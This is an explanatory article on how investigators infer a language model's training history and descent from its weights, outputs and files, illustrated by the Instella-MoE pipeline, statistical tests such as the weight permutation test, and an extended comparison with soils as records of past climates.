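# What a trained AI model reveals about its training history, and what later training erases

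## What is a model's training history, and what counts as a trace of it?

A large language model is a set of files. The largest hold its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts, and a few small ones hold settings and a vocabulary. The model's training history is everything that went into those numbers: the weights it started from, the text it learned from, any other models that supplied some of that text, and the order in which all this happened. Developers rarely publish the whole history, and what they publish is sometimes wrong. Researchers on model provenance (where a model came from) study how much of the rest an outsider can recover from the finished model.

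Someone who downloads a model may want to check its makers' claim that they built it from scratch. In *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025) give one reason to doubt such claims. A startup could download another company's model, train it a little further and claim to have trained its own from scratch, which would let it sidestep the licence. Building a model from scratch costs millions of dollars, and adapting one takes orders of magnitude less computing. Checking the claim requires knowing what "from scratch" covers, which depends on how developers make a model.

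### From random numbers to a finished model

Instella-MoE, a language model trained on AMD chips, is a good worked example. Liu, Ranjan and colleagues (2026) describe each stage of its training in *Instella-MoE Technical Report*, and they released a checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights) from every major stage.

Training starts from random weights. Before it starts, the developers need a tokenizer, which cuts text into the words and word fragments (tokens) that a model processes and generates. The Instella team used the tokenizer of DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, instead of making their own.

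Pretraining uses by far the most text. The model predicts the next token in web pages, mathematics and code, and after each batch an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to improve the predictions. Mid-training continues this process on a smaller, more carefully chosen mixture. The team ran three versions of mid-training on somewhat different mixtures, so the training history branches even within one project. They then merged the branches by averaging the three sets of weights, which practitioners call souping.

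The next stage increased the length of text the model could handle from about 4,000 tokens to about 64,000, but lowered its score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 77.1 to 62.8. Training on a further 20 billion tokens, heavy on mathematics and code, raised the score to 81.5. Someone who tested only the finished model would not guess from its score that it had dropped earlier.

At this point the model is a base model, which is good at continuing text but is not yet an assistant. Supervised fine-tuning trains it on example conversations. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses pairs of answers and makes the better kind more likely relative to the worse. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a program scores them (here, on whether they obeyed the instructions in the prompt), and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. That run produced a specialist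 in following instructions. The team then used distillation, in which one model learns from another's outputs without copying its weights. The student model wrote answers and learned to imitate the probabilities that two teachers, the specialist and the DPO checkpoint, gave for each token.

| Stage of Instella-MoE | Material | Amount | Peak learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Web text, mathematics, code | 7.1 trillion tokens | 4 × 10⁻⁴ |
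| Mid-training | Science and reasoning mixtures | About 100 billion tokens per variant | 2 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Longer context | Long documents, then mathematics and code | About 194 billion tokens, then 20 billion | 2 × 10⁻⁴, then 1 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Supervised fine-tuning | Example conversations | About 2.9 million examples | 1 × 10⁻⁴ |
| DPO | Better and worse answers | 150,000 pairs | 8 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Reinforcement learning | Prompts with checkable instructions | 29,800 prompts | 1 × 10⁻⁶ |
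| Distillation | The model's own answers | Generated during training | 1 × 10⁻⁶ |

The learning rate sets how far each update moves the weights. The peak learning rate was 5,000 times smaller in DPO than in pretraining, and a stage with such small updates can change how a model answers while leaving its weights close to where they were. Many developers then compress the model by pruning (removing layers or units) or quantisation (storing each number less precisely).

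### What an investigator may want to know

Instella-MoE was trained from scratch in the strict sense, since its weights began as random numbers. But its tokenizer came from DeepSeek, and two of Alibaba's Qwen models generated its DPO pairs, with the larger one supplying the better answer and a much weaker one the worse. Similarly, *Agaram 2.5B* (2026), a paper on a Tamil model, has "trained from scratch" in its title but reports that Google's Gemma-4-31B was the main source of the assistant replies in the generated part of the chat data. Both statements can be true because a model with no ancestor, whose weights it would have inherited, can still have a teacher, whose outputs it was trained on.

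*Model Maps* (Hong, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) lists 13 ways in which a dataset or an earlier model can feed into a new one. Only one of them, model adaptation, carries over weights. That relation is descent, which the startup in the opening case would want to hide. An investigator may instead want to know the rough mixture of the training data, or whether it included a given text, which researchers call membership inference. Other questions are whether the model learned from the outputs of another model, its teacher, and which stages of training it went through and in what order.

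A model's training history can also include components that were later removed. During pretraining and mid-training, Instella-MoE had an extra module that predicted one additional token ahead. The developers disabled it when they lengthened the context, and the finished model runs without it, but the module helped shape the weights that remain.

Answering one of these questions seldom answers another. If two models have suspiciously similar weights, either could be the parent, or both could descend from a third. An ordinary similarity score can't show which model came from the other, because it is the same in both directions.

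### Records, planted marks and traces

The easiest way to learn a model's history is to read its developers' documentation, but often there is none. *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* (Horwitz, Kurer and colleagues, 2025) found that more than half of the models on Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing them, had no documentation page, and fewer than 30% named a parent model. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) found that the share of the site's downloads going to models with disclosed training data fell from 79.3% in 2022 to 39% in 2025.

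Even good training records are incomplete. Hong and colleagues traced the sources of OLMo 3, whose developers describe it as fully open, and found 681 models, datasets, websites and other artefacts joined by 1,357 links. Some of the sources still had no name, and the same was true of all but one of the 15 model families they mapped. The OLMo team had avoided using Meta's Llama models directly because of the licence, but the map showed that some prompts in their fine-tuning data had passed through a Llama model several steps upstream, which the team had apparently missed. Probably no test of the finished weights would have detected such a weak influence.

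Records can also include events that left no trace in the model. The lineage table in *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) lists a fine-tuning run that the developers discarded because of an error in splitting the data. The released weights do not descend from that run, so examining them could not reveal that it took place.

A developer can plant a mark in a model before release to help identify it later. One method is to make the model memorise a random string, called a canary, and later test whether a suspect model can complete it. Another is to train the model to give a fixed reply to a secret trigger. In their survey *Implicit Identity Technologies for LLMs*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) call this binding provenance in advance, as opposed to inferring it afterwards. They use "fingerprint" only for characteristics that arise by themselves and call planted ones "watermarks".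 Many other papers use "fingerprint" for any trace, natural or planted, that identifies a model or its descendants, and this broader usage is more convenient here. A planted mark can give strong evidence because its owner knows what to look for and can choose something very unlikely to occur by chance. But the developer has to plan ahead and change the model, and later training may weaken the mark.

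A natural trace is any measurable feature of a finished model that depends on how its makers trained it. It doesn't have to be planned, and it can contradict a false record. But it can be ambiguous, because different training histories can leave similar features and later training can obscure earlier ones.

### Where a trace can sit

The weights are the most direct place to look for descent, because fine-tuning begins with the ancestor's own numbers and shifts them.

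Activations, the numbers a model computes internally while it processes an input, can show traces of training choices that no one would think to look for in the model's answers. Instella-MoE is a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to 6 of 64 small sub-networks, called experts, in a layer. Two DPO runs of the model differed only in whether a mechanism for spreading the load among the experts stayed on. With the mechanism on, the router's first choice of expert differed from the pre-DPO model's for 54% of tokens, compared with 5% when it was off.

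Before producing each token, a model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and even very small changes to the weights can shift these probabilities. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) sent models the single letter "x", asked for one token back and recorded the logarithms of the leading probabilities. By averaging over repeated requests, they could detect as little as one step of fine-tuning. However, the method flags any lasting shift, and new software or different chips can also cause one, so a positive result alone is not enough to determine what changed.

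Text holds less information per token, but sometimes a single odd output is enough to reveal part of a model's training history. Hong and colleagues recount a case from Anthropic's report on Claude 4, in which an early version repeated hallucinations that Claude 3 had produced. The developers worked out that they had accidentally scraped Claude 3's outputs from the web into the new model's training data.

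A model's tokenizer and configuration files can also carry traces of its training history. A tokenizer is usually built by finding the most frequent pair of adjacent symbols in a body of text, merging that pair into a new symbol, and repeating this thousands of times. The tokenizer stores the merges in order, so pairs common in French appear early if the text contained a lot of French. *Data Mixture Inference* (2024) shows how to use this order to estimate the proportions of languages and kinds of text in the tokenizer's training data. That data may differ from the model's. Applied to Instella-MoE, for example, the method would describe text that DeepSeek chose for the tokenizer. *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (2026) compares the configuration files of known parent and child models on Hugging Face to learn which settings change when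 someone adapts a model. Configuration files are weak evidence on their own because anyone can edit them.

### What the investigator can reach

Access determines which of these traces someone can use. Someone with the weights can also run the model to get its activations, probabilities and text. Someone who can only send queries gets text and perhaps probabilities. Someone looking at a suspicious social media account has only the text and doesn't know the prompts behind it.

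The literature calls these levels white-box, grey-box and black-box access, but the meaning of "grey-box" varies. In the survey by Liu and colleagues, it means limited access to a model's internals. Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026), in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, use it for the access of a company that runs someone else's model and has the logs, prompts and settings but not the weights. They add that real access is often partial, for instance weights without training data. It is safer to state what the investigator has than to rely on these labels.

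Token probabilities are getting harder to obtain. In 2025 Chauvin and colleagues found that 23% of the endpoints they could reach on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers' models, returned them on request. O'Reilly's *Don't Blame the Model* reports that OpenAI gives none for its GPT-5 models, that Anthropic has never given any, and that Google gives only the top 20. Google may since have stopped giving even those for some models. In *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, a post on Google's developer forum, a user reports getting none from either model. For many leading closed models, outsiders can therefore study only the text.

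*Reading Between the Lines* (2025) points to a large gap in reliability between methods that read a model's weights and methods that rely on its outputs, which vary from one request to the next. More queries can close part of that gap. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) measured such trade-offs for other kinds of audit and found that how far data and computing can replace access depends on the task. Extra data and computing helped more than extra access for estimating a classifier's bias, but some access to the model's internals was crucial for detecting lies.

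The investigator's reference material matters just as much. Most tests of descent need the suspected ancestor. The test in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) also needs the ancestor's training examples in the order it saw them, which normally only its developer has. Good reference material can make up for limited access to the suspect model. With only text from an unknown model, Kuditipudi and colleagues needed several hundred thousand tokens using their less compute-intensive method, but sometimes only a few hundred when they could retrain the last part of the ancestor's run on reshuffled data.

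### How a match becomes evidence

Suppose the investigator from the opening case has the suspected ancestor and 20 prompts. Experience suggests that, for each prompt, an unrelated model gives the same first word as the ancestor half the time. The downloaded model matches the ancestor's first word on 16 of the 20.

The null hypothesis is the explanation that a test is meant to reject, in this case that the two models are unrelated. If they are unrelated, and the prompts behave like separate coin tosses, the chance of 16 or more matches is 0.6%, the same as the chance of at least 16 heads in 20 tosses. This is the p-value, the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if the null hypothesis is true.

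An investigator who tests many models has to set the bar beforehand. With a bar of 15 matches, the test wrongly reports a link for 2.1% of unrelated models (its false positive rate). If true descendants match on 80% of prompts, the test also catches 80% of them (its power). Raising the bar to 16 cuts the false positive rate to 0.6% and the power to 63%. Collecting more evidence can improve both. With 40 prompts and a bar of 28, the false positive rate is 0.8% and the power is 96%. Where to set the bar depends on the consequences of each kind of mistake. Nikolić and colleagues note that a false positive may start a lawsuit or make a team retrain a sound model, while a false negative may leave a flawed model in service.

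A p-value is the probability of getting a result at least as extreme as the one observed if the models are unrelated, not the probability that they are unrelated. If the 20-prompt test is applied with a threshold of 15 to 1,000 unrelated models and 10 true descendants, it will flag about 21 unrelated models and 8 descendants, so most of the flagged models will be unrelated.

The shakiest number in this example is the one-half. Models that learned from similar web pages agree more often than one might expect, and if the true rate for unrelated models is 65%, then 16 matches are unremarkable. Nikolić and colleagues deal with this by measuring how often the suspect agrees with a set of control models. Another approach is to build the comparison out of the data itself. Chauvin and colleagues, to see whether a service has changed, take equal numbers of replies from two dates and measure the difference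 between the groups. They then pool the replies, deal them at random into two new groups and measure again, many times over. If nothing changed, the real grouping is just one more random deal. With $T$ random deals, of which $k$ give a difference at least as large as the real one, a common form of the p-value is

$$p = \frac{k+1}{T+1}.$$

It cannot fall below $1/(T+1)$, so 99 deals can never give less than 0.01, however strong the resemblance.

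Researchers define the null hypothesis differently, so rejecting it means different things in different papers. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) defines two models as independent if they started from separate random weights, even if both learned from the same data or one learned from the other's outputs. Kuditipudi and colleagues instead ask whether the suspect model is independent of the ancestor's whole training run. If a student model started from its own random weights but learned from the ancestor's answers, a positive result would be a false alarm under the first definition and correct under the second.

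## How do soils record past climates, and where does the comparison with models hold?

Soil scientists also have to infer a history from a finished object. A soil can take anything from decades to millions of years to form, nobody observed most of that time, and later conditions have altered what earlier ones left behind. Soil scientists have terms for this kind of record and have measured how reliable it is. Some of these terms suit models too, and Kuditipudi and colleagues use "palimpsestic" in the title of their paper on model provenance.

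### How a climate leaves its mark on the ground

*Soil memory* (Targulian and Goryachkin, 2004) uses the term "soil memory" both for a soil's capacity to record its surroundings and for the record itself. In the paper's account, climate and living things act on rock or sediment at a particular spot, driving daily, seasonal and yearly exchanges of water, gases and organic matter in the ground. These exchanges are not fully reversed, so each cycle leaves a tiny solid residue. Over tens to thousands of years, the residues build up and separate into layers, forming lasting solid features that scientists can see or measure.

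Retallack (2021), in *Soil, Soil Processes, and Paleosols*, describes how a clay-rich layer forms in soils under forests in humid climates. Carbonic acid in the soil water turns feldspar, a common rock mineral, into clay, and rainwater washes the clay down through cracks. One year's clay would be almost impossible to detect, but after thousands of years the layer below the surface is rich enough in clay that a person can recognise it by rubbing the soil between their fingers.

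Sediment on a lake bed or sea floor builds up in layers with the newest on top, and Targulian and Goryachkin compare it to a book. The layers give a good record of time but a poor one of place, since the material washes in from a whole catchment. Soil forms on the spot and reflects very local conditions, but successive climates act on the same ground. They compare soil to a palimpsest, a manuscript scraped and written over with some of the older writing still legible. Newer features may sit beside the older ones, mix with them or destroy them. Soil scientists call it overprinting when later processes partly or completely cover older features.

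In *"The Changing Model of Soil" Revisited* (2012), Richter and Yaalon describe volcanic soils in Mexico and Armenia that contain both carbonate from dry periods and washed-in clay from humid ones. Someone who assumed a single climate had formed these soils might infer a moderate one that never existed there. Richter and Yaalon argue that most soils are mixed records like these, because few places keep the same climate for as long as a soil takes to form.

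All of a soil's features come at first from its parent material, the rock or sediment in which it forms, and soil formation gradually replaces them with new ones. Inherited features predominate in young soils, in cold or dry regions, and on resistant material such as quartz sand. In the oldest soils of the humid tropics, nearly everything has changed, but quartz veins from the original granite can still run through what is now clay. These veins are older than the soil, so a scientist who attributed them to the tropical climate would be mistaken.

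### One trace, several histories

Bleached mineral grains are Targulian and Goryachkin's main example of an ambiguous trace. Iron compounds colour many soils brown or red, and the grains turn pale when they lose this iron. Acids remove it under humid northern forests. Waterlogging removes it by a different chemical route, in climates from cold to hot and from humid to arid. In waterlogged soils of dry regions, alkaline water can also bleach the grains. A pale grain alone therefore isn't enough to identify the climate. Targulian and Goryachkin call this isomorphism, but the more common term for different histories leaving the same trace is equifinality.

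Inferring climate from soil is also difficult because one climate can produce several kinds of soil. From the 1920s to the 1950s, many soil scientists expected each climate to have its own typical soil. They had developed this idea on the plains of Eastern Europe and North America, where rock, relief and age vary little. It failed when they mapped tropical, mountainous and volcanic regions. Under the same humid northern forest, granite and sand develop into podzols, which have a pale layer above a darker one, while basalt develops into weakly layered soils and heavy clay into waterlogged ones. Slope, vegetation and age add to the variety.

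A soil can change its appearance while the climate stays the same. A podzol on granite first develops a brown layer just under the fallen leaves. Later the top of the mineral soil turns pale and the brown layer moves deeper. Someone who compared a young podzol with an old one might wrongly infer that the climate had changed.

Targulian and Goryachkin advise against reconstructing a past environment from one selected feature. A good reconstruction explains all the features together, from single grains to whole layers. Roots, for example, can help show whether waterlogging bleached the grains. Retallack points out that roots need oxygen, so in waterlogged ground they spread in flat mats instead of growing downwards. Deep roots below a bleached layer are therefore evidence against waterlogging.

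### Dating a change from unequal rates

Overprinting affects some soil features faster than others, so a partly overprinted soil can show roughly when conditions changed. *Soils as records of past and present environments* (Sauer, 2015) starts from Dan Yaalon's 1971 classification, in which some soil properties adjust to a new environment within hundreds of years and others within thousands, while persistent ones show no change over tens of thousands to millions of years.

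Soil organic carbon can start to change within decades. Richter and Yaalon cite fields in South Carolina where forty years of forest growth added carbon to topsoil that cotton farming had depleted before 1955. The distinct layers of a podzol take thousands to tens of thousands of years to form, and the deepest tropical weathering can take millions of years.

A simple model shows how the dating works. Suppose the climate changed once, $t$ years ago, and each property has since moved towards its new value by closing a fixed fraction of the remaining gap every year. The share of the adjustment completed is then

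$$f = 1 - e^{-t/\tau},$$

where $\tau$ is the time the property needs to complete about 63% of the change. The values of $\tau$ below are only illustrations.

| Yaalon's class | Illustrative $\tau$ | Adjustment completed after 2,000 years |
|---|---|---|
| Adjusts in hundreds of years | 200 years | More than 99.9% |
| Adjusts in thousands of years | 5,000 years | 33% |
| Persistent | 500,000 years | 0.4% |

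A scientist can date the change in climate by working backwards from the last column. The rapidly adjusting property fits today's climate, so the change is not very recent. The persistent property still reflects the old climate, so it provides a baseline for measuring the change. The property in between is the most useful for dating the change. If it has moved 33% of the way, then $t = -5{,}000 \times \ln(0.67)$, or about 2,000 years.

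The accuracy of the date depends on how well the rate is known. If $\tau$ could be anywhere from 3,000 to 8,000 years, the same measurement gives a date between 1,200 and 3,200 years ago. Rates also depend on the surroundings. *Soil system and pedogenic processes* (Targulian and Krasilnikov, 2007) notes that soils in cold and hot deserts show only the effects of rapid processes, so they look young even when they are very old. If the climate changed twice, a single partly adjusted property isn't enough to distinguish the two changes.

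### What burial does to the record

A paleosol is a soil that formed in a past landscape. Some paleosols are still at the surface, but floods, landslides, volcanic ash or lava have buried most. Burial protects the soil from the direct effects of later climates, but it starts other changes.

Retallack finds three early changes harder to distinguish from the original soil formation than the later effects of great heat and pressure. Microbes consume the organic matter, so a surface layer that may once have held 5–10% carbon often keeps only a fraction of 1%. Iron compounds lose water and turn red, which makes a soil look more tropical or better drained than it was. If the buried soil sinks below the water table, microbes feeding on the remaining organic matter chemically alter the iron and turn the soil grey, often in haloes around old roots. The weight of the material above also compacts the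 layers.

A grey-green paleosol in Antarctica, about 250 million years old, has probably gone through all three early changes. Retallack thinks it was originally a forest soil, dark brown above and reddish-brown below. Its colour is now a poor guide to the climate, but its thickness, clay content and deep weathering are still informative. It formed at about 70° south, and comparable soils today form no further south than 48°, which suggests the climate was unusually warm.

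A soil can also be a poor record of climate if sediment buries it too early. Stinchcomb, Nordt and colleagues (2016) point out that many fossil soils had not come into balance with their climate when they were buried. Even if perfectly preserved, the features of these soils would mainly reflect other influences on soil formation.

### Estimating ancient rainfall

Rain washes calcium and sodium out of a soil's minerals and leaves aluminium behind, so aluminium's share tends to be larger where the climate is wetter. In *Geochemical Climofunctions from North American Soils and Application to Paleosols* (2002), Sheldon, Retallack and Tanaka turned this into a formula. They compared chemical analyses of 126 modern soils, published in 1935, with rainfall at nearby weather stations. Of the measures they tried, the best predictor was an index of weathering in the subsurface layer:

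$$\text{CIA-K} = 100 \times \frac{\mathrm{Al_2O_3}}{\mathrm{Al_2O_3 + CaO + Na_2O}}.$$

The formula counts molecules of each oxide, not their weight. It leaves out potassium because fluids can add potassium to a soil after burial. The estimated rainfall, in millimetres a year, is

$$P = 221.12\, e^{0.0197 \times \text{CIA-K}}.$$

Suppose the clay-rich layer of a paleosol is 15% aluminium oxide, 1.5% calcium oxide and 1% sodium oxide by weight. Dividing by the molecular weights (about 102, 56 and 62) gives relative amounts of 0.147, 0.027 and 0.016. The index is then 77.4, which gives an estimate of about 1,016 mm of rain a year.

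Sheldon and colleagues give a standard error of 182 mm, which puts the likely range at 834 to 1,198 mm. Lukens, Stinchcomb and colleagues (2019) showed in *Recursive Partitioning Improves Paleosol Proxies for Rainfall* that this range is too narrow. The 182 mm measures how well the formula fits the soils used to derive it, and the 1935 collection favoured mature, well-drained soils and had few from dry regions. When Lukens and colleagues refitted the formula to part of a larger, more varied collection and tested it on the rest, the typical error was about 299 mm for soils representative of the continental United States.

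The range for the example is now 717 to 1,315 mm. In the 1935 data, rainfall averaged 582 mm for grassland soils (standard deviation 181 mm) and 1,239 mm for heavily leached forest soils. The estimate therefore fits both a fairly wet grassland and a leached forest soil. If the errors follow a bell curve, about a third of true values would fall outside even this wider range. Lukens and colleagues reduced the error to 209 mm with a machine-learning method that uses ten oxides, but this method works only for rainfall up to about 1,600 mm.

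Such a rough formula can still support a conclusion when other evidence agrees. Sheldon and colleagues applied theirs to a series of paleosols in central Oregon and found that rainfall dropped from over 1,000 mm to between 600 and 800 mm around 34 million years ago. A drop of that size could be an error for any one soil, but the estimates shifted across the series. A constant bias, such as one from the local volcanic ash, would have affected soils on both sides of the change, so it would not explain the drop. For the later soils, the depth of carbonate nodules, which tend to form deeper where more rain falls, gave similar rainfall figures. The fossil plants also changed, from palms and magnolias to oaks and elms.

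### Where the comparison holds

Comparing soils with AI models can suggest useful questions, but only experiments on models can answer them, because nothing about soils is evidence about models. For example, deep weathering outlasts organic carbon for chemical reasons that have no counterpart in a model's weights.

| Likeness | In a soil | In a model | Question for experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
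| Inheritance | Formation starts with the features of the parent material | Fine-tuning starts with the ancestor's weights | How much further training hides descent? |
| Overprinting | Successive climates alter the same ground | Successive training stages adjust the same weights | Can an investigator separate one stage from the next? |
| Unequal persistence | Organic carbon responds much faster than deep weathering | Answers can change a lot while the weights barely move | Which traces last longest? |
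| Equifinality | Acid and waterlogging both bleach minerals | Shared ancestry and similar training data can both make answers agree | What else could explain a match? |

Inheritance is the closest of these similarities. A lightly fine-tuned model gets most of its features from the base model, much as a young soil gets most of its features from its parent material. Even a model trained from scratch has a kind of parent material in its initial random weights.

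How much overprinting matters depends on what the developer kept. The Instella-MoE team released a checkpoint for each major stage of training, like the separate pages of the book. Someone who has only the finished weights has the palimpsest and must try to separate the stages afterwards.

The method of dating a soil from the different rates at which its properties change applies less well to models. A year is the same length for every property of a soil, but one training step can change a model's weights much more than another, depending on the learning rate. A short period of later training with large updates might half-erase a trace, but so might a long period with small updates, so the trace's condition alone would not show how many steps had passed since it formed.

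### Where it breaks down

Experiments are far easier with models than with soils. According to Retallack, podzol formation is one of the few soil processes fast enough to recreate in a laboratory. To study the others, scientists compare soils of different ages at sites where climate, vegetation and parent material are as similar as possible. A model developer can repeat a training stage with one setting changed, as the Instella-MoE team did when they ran DPO with and without load balancing. The main limit is cost. An outsider can often afford to repeat a fine-tuning run but rarely the pretraining of a large model, and results from small models may not hold for large ones.

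Models can also be copied exactly, so any number of investigators can test the same object, whereas two soil samples from the same field always differ a little. Exact copying also makes some evidence of shared origin much stronger for models than for soils. Two soils may look alike because similar conditions formed them separately, but separate training is not a plausible explanation for two models sharing billions of identical trained weights.

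Soil scientists usually have to infer a soil's parent material from the less weathered lower part of the soil. This is difficult when the parent material is sediment, which may itself consist of eroded older soils. An investigator studying a model sometimes has a saved copy of the ancestor model it was trained from. If the two models still have the same structure, the investigator can subtract the ancestor's weights from the descendant's and see exactly how the weights changed. Without the ancestor, the investigator's position is much closer to the soil scientist's.

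Investigating a model is harder than investigating a soil because someone may have altered the evidence on purpose. A company that has copied a model may train it further to remove traces of the copying, and someone else could plant a false trace to support an accusation. A trace that survives ordinary fine-tuning may not survive training meant to erase it. The typical error of the rainfall formula grew by almost two-thirds when Lukens and colleagues tested it on a wider range of soils, even though nobody had altered those soils to defeat the test. A provenance test that has been tried only on honestly labelled models could do much worse against someone who knows how it works.

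## Can a model's weights show that it descends from another model?

Usually they can, if the investigator also has the suspected ancestor's weights. A model that starts from another model's weights inherits details that a model trained from its own random start almost never has. The test with the strongest statistical basis gives an exact p-value and can link a model to its ancestor even after hundreds of billions of tokens of further training. This test fails if someone deliberately rearranges the weights, so researchers have developed a second test for that case.

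### Random starting weights as an inherited mark

A number called the seed determines the random starting weights of a model trained from scratch. Training adjusts these weights rather than replacing them. Two models with different seeds may learn to do the same things, but they use their internal parts differently to do them.

An experiment in *Matrix-Driven Identification and Reconstruction of LLM Weight Homology* (2025) separated the effect of a model's initial weights, set by a random seed, from the effect of its training data. It compared four models, one for each combination of two seeds and two datasets (general text and mathematical text). Models with the same seed had clearly matching weights even when trained on different datasets, while models with different seeds had no significant match even when trained on the same dataset. Shared data did produce similar patterns in the attention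 modules, which combine information from different positions in the text, so a loose resemblance between weights is not enough to show that one model descends from another.

Strictly speaking, matching weights show a shared starting point. In practice, this nearly always means one model descends from the other or both descend from a common ancestor. But two teams that happened to use the same seed, software and model shape could start with identical random weights without any copying.

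### The permutation test

Each layer of a typical language model contains a block of hidden units. Each unit uses its incoming weights to combine the block's inputs into a single number, which it sends on through its outgoing weights. The block then adds up the contributions of all its units. Since the order of the terms doesn't affect a sum, swapping the fifth unit with the ninth, along with all their weights, leaves the model's answers exactly the same. A descendant inherits this arbitrary order from the original model.

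Zhu and colleagues turned this into a statistical test. If the developer had shuffled the units of the random starting model, training would have produced the same finished model with its units shuffled in the same way, because standard training algorithms adjust a unit according to its weights, not its position in the list. Every order was equally likely at the start, so training was as likely to produce a shuffled copy of the finished model as the model itself. Making such a copy takes almost no compute.

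The investigator measures how well the model's units line up with the suspect's, then repeats the measurement with copies in which the units are shuffled. The original order should fit far better than the shuffled ones if the suspect is a descendant, but could rank anywhere among them if the suspect is unrelated.

The table shows a toy example with four hidden units in each model. Each entry is the cosine similarity between the incoming weights of a unit in model A and those of a unit in model B. A value of 1 means the two sets of weights are proportional, and a value near 0 means they are unrelated.

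| | B's unit 1 | B's unit 2 | B's unit 3 | B's unit 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's unit 1 | 0.92 | 0.05 | −0.10 | 0.12 |
| A's unit 2 | 0.08 | 0.88 | 0.03 | −0.06 |
| A's unit 3 | −0.04 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.07 |
| A's unit 4 | 0.11 | −0.09 | 0.02 | 0.94 |

In the original order, the similarities add up to 0.92 + 0.88 + 0.90 + 0.94 = 3.64. Four units have 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 possible orders, and the best of the other 23, which swaps A's first and last units, totals 2.01. If the models were unrelated, the original order would have the highest total with a probability of 1/24, so the p-value is about 0.042. With only four units, the p-value can't be smaller than this, however close the match.

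Ten hidden units can be ordered in 3.6 million ways, and real models have far more units. One block of Llama 3.1-8B, a Meta model with 8 billion weights, has 14,336 hidden units, and the number of ways to order them is more than 53,000 digits long. Extremely small p-values are therefore possible in principle, but reaching them by trying shuffles one at a time would take far too long.

Zhu and colleagues found a shortcut. An algorithm pairs every unit in one model with a unit in the other so that the total similarity is as high as possible. If the models are unrelated, every pairing is equally likely, so the investigator can calculate how often chance would produce a given result instead of simulating it. The test measures how closely the pairing follows the original order with Spearman's rank correlation,

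$$r = 1 - \frac{6\sum_{i} d_i^2}{h(h^2-1)},$$

where $h$ is the number of hidden units and $d_i$ is the difference in position between the two units in pair $i$. The correlation is 1 if every unit pairs with the one in the same position, as in the toy case, and close to 0 if positions are unrelated. To get a p-value, the test compares

$$t = r\sqrt{\frac{h-2}{1-r^2}}$$

with a standard statistical distribution (Student's t with $h-2$ degrees of freedom). With thousands of units, even a weak correlation is strong evidence. For 14,336 units, a correlation of only 0.1 gives $t \approx 12$ and a p-value below 10⁻³². Shuffling the units in one block leaves the other blocks alone, so each block gives separate evidence, and a standard formula, Fisher's method, combines the p-values of all the blocks.

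The p-value is valid whatever data the models learned from, provided that one of the two models meets two conditions. Its initialization must be random, with every ordering of its units equally likely, and its training must not depend on the units' positions. The usual training methods meet both conditions, though a method that set each unit's learning rate by its position would violate the second. The test requires no assumptions about the other model, so developers who test a suspect model against their own can rely on the false positive rate without trusting what the suspect's makers say.

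### What the test found

Zhu and colleagues applied the test to 21 public models with the same architecture as Llama 7B. The models belonged to six families, each trained from its own random starting weights, and 69 of their 210 pairs were related. The test found all 69, each with a p-value below 2.2 × 10⁻³⁰⁸, about the smallest number that ordinary computer arithmetic can handle at full precision. A p-value this small rules out coincidence, but not the possibility that a file was mislabelled. The p-values of the unrelated pairs were spread evenly between 0 and 1, as they should be.

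One of the related models was Llemma, a mathematics model trained from Code Llama, which Meta had made by training Llama 2 further on program code. The training between Llama 2 and Llemma used 750 billion tokens in total, more than a third of the amount Meta used to make Llama 2. The p-value was still too small for the computer to represent.

The models' outputs were a much less reliable sign of descent. Code Llama descends from Llama 2, but its next-token probabilities differed more from Llama 2's than those of the first Llama and Amber, two models that don't descend from Llama 2. Raw distances between weights can also mislead, because heavy fine-tuning may move a descendant further from its ancestor than some unrelated models are. Comparing the distance with the distances for shuffled copies corrects for this. With 99 shuffles, every related pair reached the minimum possible p-value of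 0.01.

The test also showed that Miqu-70B, a leaked model from the French company Mistral, descends from Llama 2-70B. The p-value was again too small for the computer to represent. Two other models with the same architecture, Llama 3.1-70B and Palmyra-Fin-70B, had p-values of 0.57 and 0.54 when compared with Llama 2-70B.

As a harder check for false positives, Zhu and colleagues trained two OLMo models with the same architecture on the same dataset, changing only the random initial weights and the order of the data. They compared the two after 100 million, 1 billion, 10 billion and 18 billion tokens. None of the matching test's p-values was below 0.1, so the test did not falsely indicate shared ancestry.

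A positive result, like an ordinary similarity score, doesn't show which model descends from the other. A negative result doesn't rule out that one model was trained on the other's outputs, because under Zhu and colleagues' null hypothesis, a student with its own random start counts as independent of its teacher. A company could therefore train such a model entirely on a competitor's outputs and pass the test without falsifying anything.

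### Rearranged weights and changed architectures

Anyone who understands the permutation test can defeat it by shuffling the model's hidden units after fine-tuning. The model works exactly as before, but its units no longer line up with the ancestor's, so the test loses its power to detect descent. Its false positive rate stays correct.

Zhu and colleagues' second test works even if someone has reordered a model's hidden units. In Llama and many similar models, each hidden unit computes two numbers from its input, called the gate and up values, and multiplies them. Anyone who reorders the units has to move each unit's gate and up weights together, or the model will multiply the wrong numbers. The test feeds the same text to both models and pairs their units twice, once by gate values and once by up values. In related models, the two pairings should agree even after reordering. In unrelated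 models, a unit's best match by gate values doesn't help predict its best match by up values.

The drawback is that the result is no longer an exact p-value. Zhu and colleagues could not prove that it has the correct distribution for unrelated models, because they could not list every way to alter weights without changing the output. When they checked it on the 141 unrelated pairs, the values were spread almost evenly between 0 and 1, as p-values would be. But even counting all 32 blocks of each pair separately, this gives only about 4,500 values, too few to check the probability of a one-in-a-million result. A result of 10⁻³⁰⁰ is therefore very strong evidence that two models are related, but it is not literally a probability.

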